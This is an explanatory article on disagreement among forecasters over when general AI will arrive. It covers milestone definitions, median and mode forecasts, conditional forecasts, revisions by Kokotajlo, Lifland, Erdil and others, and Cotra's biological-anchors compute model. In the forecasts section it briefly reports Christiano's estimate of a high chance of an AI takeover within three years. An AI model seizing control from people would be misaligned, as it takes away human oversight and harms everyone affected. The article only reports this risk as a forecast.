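# Expert disagreement over when general AI will arrive

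## What a forecast of general AI says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across cognitive work. Researchers disagree widely about when it will arrive. In late 2026, some forecasters expected AI to replace the best human AI researchers within about a year, while others expected the full automation of work around 2040 or later. People in the field call these predictions timelines.

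Much of the argument takes place in public among the same people. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group known for predicting that general AI will arrive soon. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, measures AI systems against a list of human abilities. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, doubts that current methods will lead to general AI. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, has argued that full automation is decades away.

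A usable timeline gives a milestone, a probability and a date. "A 50% chance, by the end of 2031, of AI that can do any remote job" has all three, so anyone can check later how it fared. "AGI by 2030" has a date, but its milestone is vague and it gives no probability. Public statements often leave out the probability. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* points out that it is unclear how probable the company thinks this is. Some of the company's wording, such as "we expect", suggests a probability above 50%, while other wording sounds weaker. If powerful AI doesn't arrive by then, the miss will count much more heavily against a forecast of 80% than against one of 20%.

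### The milestones

The term AGI is also a problem because almost everyone defines it differently. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which describes the group's forecasting model, mostly replaces the term with narrower milestones that other writers now use too.

The nearest milestone is the Automated Coder (AC). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines it as an AI so capable that the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding, if it had to choose. The model uses a stricter definition, in which the AI, with 5% of the company's computing power and no human coders, must do the work as fast as human coders would without AI. Both definitions compare AI alone with people alone. A company could pass this point and still keep its engineers, because people working with AI may do better than either alone.

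The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which can do the coding for AI research and has the research taste of the best human researchers. Research taste is the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and interpreting the results. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places the SAR roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

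Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) extends the comparison beyond AI companies, to AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Under the AI Futures Project's test, the system must be able to fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It need not do all of these jobs at once, but it must be able to do any tenth of them using half of the country's AI computing power. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that "AGI" in the group's charts means TED-AI. Artificial superintelligence (ASI), which newspapers often report alongside AGI, is more capable still, with a lead over the best humans twice as large as the best humans' lead over the median professional.

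TED-AI excludes physical work such as plumbing and surgery. Automating all occupations requires machines that can do that work too, and forecasters often expect it much later. In a 2023 survey, AI academics gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every possible task and 2116 for all occupations becoming fully automatable, though the wording of the questions accounts for some of the gap.

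Even when AI could automate an occupation, employers may not yet have done so. Visible economic change also depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use. Some forecasters define their milestone by this last step. In an influential 2020 report, for example, the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast the arrival of "transformative AI", meaning AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution. Malcolm Murray, an author of the International AI Safety Report, expects diffusion to be slow. In remarks to the Guardian that appear in Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, he said he thinks the enormous inertia of the real world will delay any complete change in society.

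Two people who forecast 2029 and 2040 may agree about everything if the first date is for an Automated Coder (AC) and the second is for the automation of all occupations. Around the turn of 2026, Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland gave different dates for two milestones, with even odds of an AC by some point in 2032 and of TED-AI by January 2035. In a November 2026 review of the debate, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists other endpoints that people have in mind when they talk about timelines, including the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

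Forecasters also disagree about how far apart the milestones are. Mowshowitz expects a SAR to lead quickly to TED-AI, because a company would set it to work on building better AI. The AI Futures Project's simulations range from superintelligence arriving a few months after SAR to a burst of progress that fizzles out, with further progress waiting on more computing power. Treating the milestones as one event leaves out little of what a forecaster believes if they expect a short gap, but most of it if they expect a long one.

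People can also agree on a milestone, expect the same technical progress and still name different years. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, by the research group Epoch AI, notes that someone with a long timeline need not expect slow gains on benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. They may instead think that benchmarks reveal little about general ability. Epoch AI sees this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize. In April 2026 Kokotajlo estimated that the time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete at a given success rate, was doubling about every four months, a pace that would increase it eightfold in a year. Forecasters must judge separately whether that growth indicates when a company could do without its engineers.

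### Median, mode and the long tail

A careful forecaster spreads probability over many years, and the headline date summarizes that spread. It is usually the median, the date by which the forecaster gives even odds that the milestone has arrived, but sometimes it is the mode, the single most likely year.

In a symmetrical distribution, the median and the mode are the same. Forecasts of when general AI will arrive are lopsided, because general AI cannot arrive in the past but could take fifty years or never come. This shape, called a long right tail, makes the median later than the mode. The invented forecast below, made at the start of 2026, illustrates the gap.

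| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 4% | 4% |
| 2027 | 13% | 17% |
| 2028 | 11% | 28% |
| 2029 | 9% | 37% |
| 2030 | 7% | 44% |
| 2031 | 6% | 50% |
| 2032 | 5% | 55% |
| 2033–2040 | 20% | 75% |
| 2041–2060 | 13% | 88% |
| After 2060, or never | 12% | – |

No year has a higher probability than 2027, so 2027 is the mode. The cumulative probability reaches 50% at the end of 2031, so the median is more than four years later. The same forecaster can truthfully say that 2027 is the most likely year and that they think there is an 83% chance general AI will not have arrived by the end of that year. The forecast has no average date because it includes the possibility that general AI never arrives.

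The median and the mode can also change separately, so a change in one is little evidence of a change in the other. If the forecaster moves two points from 2027 to 2028, the mode rises by a year and the median does not change. If the forecaster instead moves six points from 2029–2031 to the last row, the median rises to 2033 and the mode does not change.

Real forecasts can be more lopsided than this. In August 2026 Lifland gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. The 50% date is about two and a half years after the 10% date, but more than forty years before the 90% date. Quoting only "2030" leaves out the chance Lifland gave that the milestone would come within a year and the chance that it would take decades longer.

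### The title of *AI 2027*

The best-known confusion between mode and median concerns *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of the coming years published in April 2025. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten, AI coding agents in the story speed up AI research until the systems pass human level in mid-2027 and reach superintelligence by early 2028. Many readers took the title as the authors' estimate of when this would happen.

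AI 2027 places the arrival of general AI in its authors' modal year, the single year they thought most likely. That year was also Kokotajlo's median when they began the first draft in January 2024, but by February 2025, two months before publication, he had moved his median to 2028. Lifland's median for AGI was 2031. In his post, Alexander mentioned Kokotajlo's later median and suggested reading the story as a fast scenario, at about the 80th percentile for speed. The scenario's website had no prominent note about mode and median until November 2025.

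A scenario is also more detailed than a forecast. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the scenario's authors chose what seemed most likely on the large questions, then had to fill in specifics that were each improbable. They gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AIs develop in the story. Whether one of these details turns out right or wrong is therefore only weak evidence about the authors' timelines.

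At the end of December 2025 the group published its new model, with later dates, and in January several newspapers reported a retreat. The Guardian said Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom", in a story that the Irish Examiner also ran as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* correctly described 2027 as the year the group had thought most likely, then compared that year with the new model's dates, the 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence.

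Those later dates came from running the model once with every input at its median value, so they were not modes. Such a run gives a third kind of summary, which can differ noticeably from the median of many simulations. The inputs were also Lifland's, which the model's website showed by default, rather than Kokotajlo's. AI Futures Project replied that month with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which objects to both mix-ups and concedes that the group had not displayed its old medians or its new modes very prominently. Compared using the same kind of summary, each author's forecasts for AGI in the sense of TED-AI had moved as follows.

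| Forecaster and summary | April 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, mode | 2027 | 2029 |
| Kokotajlo, median | 2028 | December 2030 |
| Lifland, mode | 2027 | 2028 |
| Lifland, median | 2031 | January 2035 |

The newspapers were right that the forecasts had lengthened. Kokotajlo's median moved about two and a half years later, and Lifland's about three and a half. But a reader who subtracted 2027 from 2034 would get a delay of seven years, which is longer than either man's forecast moved. The Independent itself quoted Kokotajlo's remark that the group's timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published".

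The clarification also confused people. One reader asked why the AI Futures Project expected AGI before a superhuman coder, an easier milestone close to the Automated Coder. The table in the post gave 2029 and 2028 for AGI, and 2030 and 2033 for the coder. The project replied that the AGI years were modes and the coder years were medians.

### Forecasts with a condition attached

Many forecasts are conditional. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues wrote that a SAR would likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The condition matters because they were calling for such a slowdown.

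Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of a SAR by the end of 2027 if nobody slows AI development, and 10% if companies or governments do. If the chance of a slowdown is 30%, the overall probability is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. The milestone is therefore more likely than not only if nobody slows development. The condition also affects how to score the forecast. If governments halted frontier development in the spring of 2027 and there was no SAR by that December, we would learn almost nothing about whether the 60% was sound.

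Forecasters do not always know which question they are answering. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledged in August 2026 that its forecasters had been unclear about whether their dates allowed for non-technical slowdowns. Their supporting documents implied that they did, but some of the forecasters had explicitly assumed there would be no such slowdowns. Their forecasts since then assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. The earlier dates are therefore a little harder to interpret, and comparing them with the newer ones requires some care.

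The condition "if it comes this century" is easier to overlook. A forecaster might give a 30% chance that AGI will not arrive before 2100, and a median date of 2050 if it does arrive by then. The forecaster's probability of AGI by 2050 is then half of the remaining 70%, or 35%. Reporting this forecast as "even odds by 2050" overstates that probability by 15 percentage points. The error is larger for forecasters who are more doubtful that AGI will arrive this century.

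Conditional forecasts can also help show where forecasters disagree. For *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, asked experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) how likely a threefold acceleration in AI progress was. When METR asked them to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the two groups moved closer together, with medians of 20.5% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. Supposing only that AI had beaten people on a set of day-long research tasks would have changed little, because many in both groups already expected that by 2027.

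## The range of public forecasts

By the end of November 2026, the dates by which the best-known forecasters gave even odds of general AI arriving ranged from 2027 to 2040. Most of the forecasters with early dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. The forecasters also chose different milestones.

### Forecasts from 2026

The AI Futures Project forecasts some of the earliest dates. On November 10, Lifland and colleagues wrote that all of them now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would likely arrive in 2027. They were less confident about Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), putting the chance of its arrival before 2028 at 35–65%.

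Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and previously led AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. Speaking to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at almost everything, within a year if developers do not slow down. In his Hinton Lectures the same month, he spoke of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. This is a different forecast, because very capable AI could arrive and leave people in control. He thought the chance of a takeover would be about even if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He added that any such number is a subjective opinion, since there is no quantitative model or set of similar past events to base it on.

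Zvi Mowshowitz is slightly more cautious than the AI Futures Project and puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat under 50%. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default, but he thinks anyone who gives it a negligible chance is clearly mistaken. The podcaster Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), although he has argued for a year and a half that current models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities.

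In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026), Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He thinks AI is already smart enough in one sense, since it can answer questions about quantum physics, but it still gets confused, hallucinates and handles long independent work badly. If current trends continue, AI would overcome these limits near the early end of his range. His later dates allow for a shortage of computing power around 2028, some hidden flaw that makes existing AI unsuitable for many jobs, and the possibility that he is wrong about everything.

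Alexander estimates adoption separately, giving even odds that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of being able to do 90% of them. He compares this to the personal computer, which took about 20 years to spread through most jobs after it became useful. He also gives even odds that AI will surpass the top human geniuses in 90% of fields within four years of AGI. He therefore expects superhuman AI to arrive, in most cases, before employers have finished adopting human-level AI.

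Alexander says he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, and prefers Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's. One reason is that he cannot fully follow Kokotajlo's argument that a shortage of computing power would not slow improvements in algorithms. But Lifland has since moved to much earlier dates, so Alexander may no longer forecast 2034.

Company leaders often talk about AI that improves AI rather than about AGI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, forecast a 60% chance of recursive self-improvement (RSI) by the end of 2028 (linked in *Eliezer Yudkowsky Post-Debate Reaction*, by the podcaster Liron Shapira, 2026). RSI means that AI systems build better successors, which then do the same. In October 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, announced an internal goal of having a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and said that the company might totally fail to reach it.

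Google's leaders have described recursive self-improvement (RSI) as already under way, in remarks that give no date for general AI. *2027*, by the blogger therandomarchivist, quotes the company's co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October 2026 that Google was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". Two weeks later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said he expected RSI to speed up the company's work further over the next twelve months. Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 is still the earliest of the forecasts here. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project, an outside forecaster, reported that some company researchers it respects expected automated AI research sooner than it did, and were saying so in private as well as in public.

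In *Three Red Lines We're About to Cross Toward AGI* (2025), a Machine Learning Street Talk podcast discussion with Kokotajlo, Hendrycks argued that people have only years, not decades, to prevent a catastrophe. Marcus argued that the field has not solved basic problems of cognition that he raised in 2001, which he thinks must be solved before general AI can arrive.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date or probability | Stated | Condition |
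|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, Lifland and co-authors | SAR | Likely in 2027 | November 2026 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Kokotajlo, Lifland and co-authors | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Christiano | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 within a year | November 2026 | Developers do not slow down |
| Mowshowitz | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | November 2026 | No collective action to slow AI |
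| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion | Above 50% before 2029 | November 2026 | No substantial slowdown |
| Erdil | Intelligence explosion | 10–20% within three years | November 2026 | – |
| Altman | True automated AI researcher | March 2028 | October 2025 | A company goal, not a forecast |
| Clark | Recursive self-improvement | 60% by the end of 2028 | By May 2026 | – |
| Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 | November 2026 | – |
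| Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 | June 2026 | – |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 | November 2026 | – |
| Hendrycks | Time left to prevent a catastrophe | "Years, not decades" | June 2025 | – |
| Marcus | General AI | No year; basic problems of cognition come first | June 2025 | – |

The forecasts from November 2026 are not independent of one another. That autumn METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had in the past. Lifland and colleagues call this estimate the biggest single reason for their new dates, and Mowshowitz describes Christiano's predictions as another prominent reaction to it. If METR's estimate is too high, several of the earliest dates are probably too early. Mowshowitz also questions how much anyone should have learned from the estimate, because OpenAI and Anthropic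 had already described their internal pace of development. He thinks forecasters should have made a large part of the change to their dates months earlier.

### Kokotajlo, Marcus and Hendrycks in June 2025

The discussion on Machine Learning Street Talk came out on June 24, 2025, less than three months after *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo gave a median forecast of 2028 for AGI, based on trends in computing power. Marcus replied that more computing power would not fix the gaps he had pointed out in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*. As an example, the group discussed current AI's failure to play chess reliably. They also argued about whether outside tools could fill these gaps and how soon AI would outperform the best human programmers. Marcus offered an alternative scenario in which the field turns to neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit rules and symbols.

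Hendrycks's "years, not decades" fits Kokotajlo's 2028 and a date in the early 2030s equally well, so it doesn't give a specific date for AGI.

The three agreed more about how companies behave. Machine Learning Street Talk presented all of them as critics of a race among developers who openly distrust one another. Before discussing timelines, they talked about three red lines, or limits AI developers should not cross, and the idea that winning the race would give a company or country a lasting advantage. Someone who expects general AI much later than Kokotajlo does can still want such limits, because competition may push companies to take risks with weaker systems too.

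Marcus has been harsher about the *AI 2027* scenario itself. In a post quoted by The Independent, he compared it to a Netflix thriller and called it "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". A reader could agree with him about the scenario and still think AGI has a sizeable chance of arriving before 2030.

### Kokotajlo and Erdil in November 2026

Kokotajlo and Erdil met on Patel's podcast on November 27, 2026. Erdil had by then joined Google DeepMind as a researcher. Patel (2026) writes in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that he had expected a debate but that his guests agreed on much more than he had thought they would.

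Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed mainly about the likelihood of an intelligence explosion, in which AI-run research rapidly produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo gave this more than a 50% chance before 2029. Patel summarized Erdil's estimate for the same period as around 20%, but Erdil himself said "maybe" 10–20% over the next three years. Those three years run almost to the end of 2029, so his figure for the period before 2029 should be a little lower.

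Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give a high probability to what he called a software-only singularity. In this scenario, a company has a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. Better AI systems learn to use both more efficiently for AI research, which produces better systems, and the loop runs through many orders of magnitude of improvement before it fizzles out. The company might make ten years of progress in six months.

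Kokotajlo's case has two steps. Companies first automate all of AI research, which he thought slightly more likely than not in 2027, though it might take until 2028 or 2029. Progress then speeds up, more likely than not by a lot. He expects weaknesses of current AI, such as its need for huge amounts of data, to disappear fairly quickly once that happens. His scenario requires both steps. If he gave automation an 80% chance before 2029, for example, he would need to give the large acceleration that follows at least a 63% chance for the whole scenario to be as likely as not. Erdil disagrees mainly about the acceleration.

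Patel writes that Kokotajlo "expects superintelligence next year". Kokotajlo's opening statement made a weaker claim, that the automation of AI research in 2027 was "slightly more likely than not". The acceleration would still have to follow that automation.

Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, which is compatible with his 10–20% probability of an explosion. If an explosion brought full automation, 10–20% of his probability would fall within the next three years and another 30–40% between then and 2040. By the end of 2027, he expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online game store, and can control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

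Both men think there is no sensible plan for AI that could transform the world, and that one is needed whichever of them is right about the odds. A 20% chance of such a transformation is enough to justify preparing for it. They also agree that antagonizing China is a mistake if making superintelligence go well will require a global treaty.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors want companies to pause or substantially slow frontier development now, ideally across the industry, and then governments to reach an international agreement. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. The gap in their probabilities matters more for this question, because a pause has immediate drawbacks and its benefits depend on how soon the danger arrives. But timelines may not fully explain the disagreement. Patel reports that they also disagreed about how well powerful future AIs would treat people, and about how reassuring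 it is that current AIs mostly seem nice.

### How the dates have moved

Kokotajlo and Lifland have the longest public record of revising their forecasts. The AI Futures Project collected the median dates they gave for AGI between 2018 and January 2026. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that the group reported in April.

| When stated | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | – |
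| Early 2020 | About 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | About 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

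The earliest entries are rough. On the forecasting site Metaculus in 2018, Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040, from which the project guessed a median of around 2070. It inferred the 2050 date from a similar answer of 40%. His November 2020 date is for a "point of no return", not AGI, so the change of milestone may explain part of the apparent twenty-year drop in 2020.

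Kokotajlo's median forecast reached 2027 in December 2022, after he joined OpenAI, and stayed there for two years. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because Lifland and another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, convinced him with an argument about the gap between benchmark scores and real work. In an August 2025 post that appears in FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025), he attributed a further delay to better forecasting models and slightly slower progress than he had expected.

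Lifland started with a much later date. In 2021 he forecast 2060, discounting short timelines because he thought people drawn to AI safety were biased toward them. The next year he moved to about 2050, after badly underestimating how fast AI would improve on MATH and MMLU, benchmarks of mathematical and general academic knowledge. In 2024 he moved to 2035, and says this was at least partly because he was spending time around people with shorter timelines. Spending time with such people provides much weaker evidence than a benchmark result, and forecasters rarely record such an influence. He lengthened his forecast again in 2025 after correcting errors in the group's model and seeing evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down.

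In October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told Patel that it would take about a decade to make AI agents actually work. He described his timelines as five to ten times more pessimistic than those at a San Francisco AI party, but still optimistic compared with those of people who dismiss AI. Antena 3 reported Malcolm Murray as saying that many people had moved their estimates later during 2025 as they realized how uneven AI's abilities were.

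That mood did not last. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), Karpathy dismissed agents as "slop" in October, but two months later he was calling them "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession". He had changed his mind about how useful coding agents were, which is different from giving a new date for AGI. The AI Futures Project did change its dates, mostly for the Automated Coder (AC), a nearer milestone.

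| When stated | Kokotajlo, median for AC | Lifland, median for AC |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April, they cited faster growth in time horizons, and Kokotajlo was also impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. By August, Kokotajlo was slightly more confident because three ways of estimating when an AC would arrive had produced similar dates. He also estimated that events were moving about 75% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a pace that would lead to an AC in mid-2027.

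Lifland kept a later date than the model's in August because he expected the model to contain unknown mistakes and thought shortages of data might slow progress. He wrote in the AI Futures Project update that similar caution had helped him before. In April 2025 he had put his median for a superhuman coder at 2030 when the model gave December 2028, and his date now looked better.

Kokotajlo and Lifland disagreed mostly about how late an AC might arrive. As Lifland and colleagues reported in August, Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of an AC by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Lifland's 10% date was only five months later than Kokotajlo's, but his 90% date was 2070. Their co-author Brendan Halstead fell in between, with a median of January 2029 and a 90% date of January 2050. He had widened the model's range because its 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 seemed too confident to him.

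In November, METR's report led both Kokotajlo and Lifland to move their central dates for a SAR to 2027. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds of one before 2029, and Lifland's median had been around 2030. Kokotajlo had also named 2027 from 2022 to early 2025, but that date was for AGI in the sense of TED-AI.

Erdil's forecast has also moved earlier. On an Epoch AI podcast, he recalled a November 2023 dialogue in which Kokotajlo had the shortest timeline, Ajeya Cotra's was about three times longer, and his own was about three times longer than hers. Kokotajlo's median for AI able to do 99% of remote jobs was then 2027, about four years away, which implies 35 to 40 years for Erdil. In 2025, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, his co-founder at Mechanize, appeared on Patel's podcast. The episode description in Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* gave them "2045+ timelines". They did not find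 an intelligence explosion plausible, but they expected the economy eventually to double every year or two.

Erdil's 2040 date is about five to fifteen years earlier than his 2025 view, depending on whether that view is taken as "2045+" or as the thirty years in the title. The two forecasts may also not refer to exactly the same milestone. His view of an intelligence explosion has changed more clearly, from not plausible to a 10–20% chance within three years. In 2023 his median was more than thirty years later than Kokotajlo's, and now it is about thirteen years later. But Kokotajlo's date is about a year away, so Erdil still expects a wait roughly ten times longer.

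## Estimating the computing power general AI needs

The oldest quantitative method still used to forecast general AI is to guess how much computation it would take to train such a system, then project when developers will have access to that much. The best-known example is the "biological anchors" report that Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a large charitable foundation.

Researchers measure computation by counting arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations (a one followed by 23 zeros). Better algorithms can do the same job with fewer operations, so forecasters often use effective compute, which is the number of operations multiplied by how much more efficient algorithms have become. If algorithms become 100 times more efficient than those of 2020, a training run of 10²⁶ operations counts as 10²⁸ in 2020 terms.

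### From the brain to a training run

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) takes the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asks how much computation it took to produce such a brain. Her central estimate is that a brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations per second. She assumes transformative AI would need about ten times as many, because human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones.

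Cotra's evidence on that last point was weak. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, Scott Alexander relayed a criticism from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, who noted that she had relied on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later, so they are little evidence about the algorithms of 2020.

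Cotra next estimated the computation needed for training, and here her anchors differ enormously. The lowest is based on a human lifetime. A person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to grow from a baby to peak productivity, which at 10¹⁵ operations per second comes to 10²⁴ operations. That is only about ten times what DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. She doubted that so little would be enough, since companies could already have afforded it, and raised the estimate by several factors of ten.

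The highest anchor is the total computation performed over evolution since the first animals with neurons. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ of our ancestors and their relatives were alive at any time and that each had roughly the brain of a tiny worm, which performs 10⁴ operations per second. Together they would have performed 10²⁵ operations per second for about 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 10⁴¹ operations in total.

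Most of her weight went to three anchors in between, which treat the future system as a very large neural network with about as much processing power as a brain. For these she multiplied three numbers:

training computation = operations per second × seconds per data point × number of data points

The number of data points grows with the size of the network. The length of a data point, which Cotra calls the effective horizon, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse. It may be about a second for predicting the next word of a text, but months or years for learning a difficult new skill. A network that performs 10¹⁶ operations per second and trains on 10¹⁴ data points of about nine hours each needs roughly 3 × 10³⁴ operations in total, which is her median for a medium horizon. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty, because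 she found everything from one second to several years plausible.

A sixth anchor also assumes a brain's processing power and a long horizon, but gives the network only as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes.

| Anchor | Median operations needed, with 2020 algorithms | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon (up to 17 minutes) | 10³¹ | 20% |
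| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon (up to 12 days) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon (up to 32 years) | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor suggests | – | 10% |

For the last row, Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century.

### From computation to a date

Cotra then projected when a developer could afford these amounts. According to Epoch AI, she expected spending on the largest training run to rise rapidly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the richest country's GDP. She expected the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years, and better algorithms to halve the amount needed roughly every two to three years. She expected each trend to level off eventually.

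Combining the two halves of the model gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

Two years later Cotra moved her median to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. She now thought it would be enough for AI to automate most AI research, which could then produce everything else. This lower threshold also made short horizons more plausible. She had also found that her original estimate of how much computation a dollar could buy in 2020 was almost ten times too low. She said that most of the changes came from further thought and conversation, and few from events. Cotra, who now works at METR, made new forecasts in January 2026 and soon afterward wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), that those for software engineering already felt much too conservative.

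The date depends heavily on the growth rates. Suppose general AI needs 10,000 times more effective compute than the largest training run so far. If hardware and spending together provide 4 times as much computation each year and algorithms make it 3 times as efficient, effective compute grows 12-fold a year and reaches the required level in about 3.7 years. If algorithms improve only 1.3-fold a year, effective compute grows 5.2-fold a year and takes about 5.6 years to reach that level.

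In the faster case, underestimating the requirement by a factor of ten makes a forecast only about eleven months too early. An error in the growth rate matters more the further computing power has to grow. Growth of twelve factors of ten, roughly the distance from GPT-3 to Cotra's medium-horizon anchor, would take about 11 years at the faster rate and about 17 at the slower one.

### The parameter that was wrong

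Alexander looked back at the report in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* in February 2026. He thinks Cotra was right about the most contested matters. AI did improve mainly through more computation, and she came close on spending and the price of hardware. Her large error was in algorithms, which she expected to become about 1.3 times more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 3.

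His numbers come from a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared Cotra's assumptions with data collected by Epoch AI. They implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Algorithms account for a factor of about 2.3 in that threefold gap, and computation itself accounts for the remaining factor of 1.3, partly because companies began to train their models for longer, which Cotra had left out.

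Cotra had based her figure mainly on work by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, and found that the computation required halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. Cotra assumed slower progress than this because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but not on a transformative system that nobody has built yet. Later research found that measured progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the simple improvements. Matching AlexNet was an easy task, so the estimate would have been far too low even without Cotra's reduction. She had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

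Crox put the corrected numbers into a 2023 version of the model by Tom Davidson, and the median became 2030. Davidson's version also allows AI to speed up AI research and so already had a median of 2043, which means the corrected inputs explain only the last 13 years of the change. Alexander observes that 2030 matches current opinion. This is weaker support than it sounds, because general AI has not arrived and current opinion could also be wrong.

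Some early critics had found the model's weak point. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate model depended on just one or two numbers, and mentioned in passing that its forecast of algorithmic progress relied on a single paper about image recognition. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, wrote that the model was overconfident because it used fixed values for the price of computation and the efficiency of algorithms. If Cotra had given these ranges, as she did for the anchors, the model would have put more probability on early dates.

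The anchors are strange, but they affect the result less than one might expect because the high and low ones roughly cancel out. Alexander reports that using only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the result.

### Yudkowsky's objection

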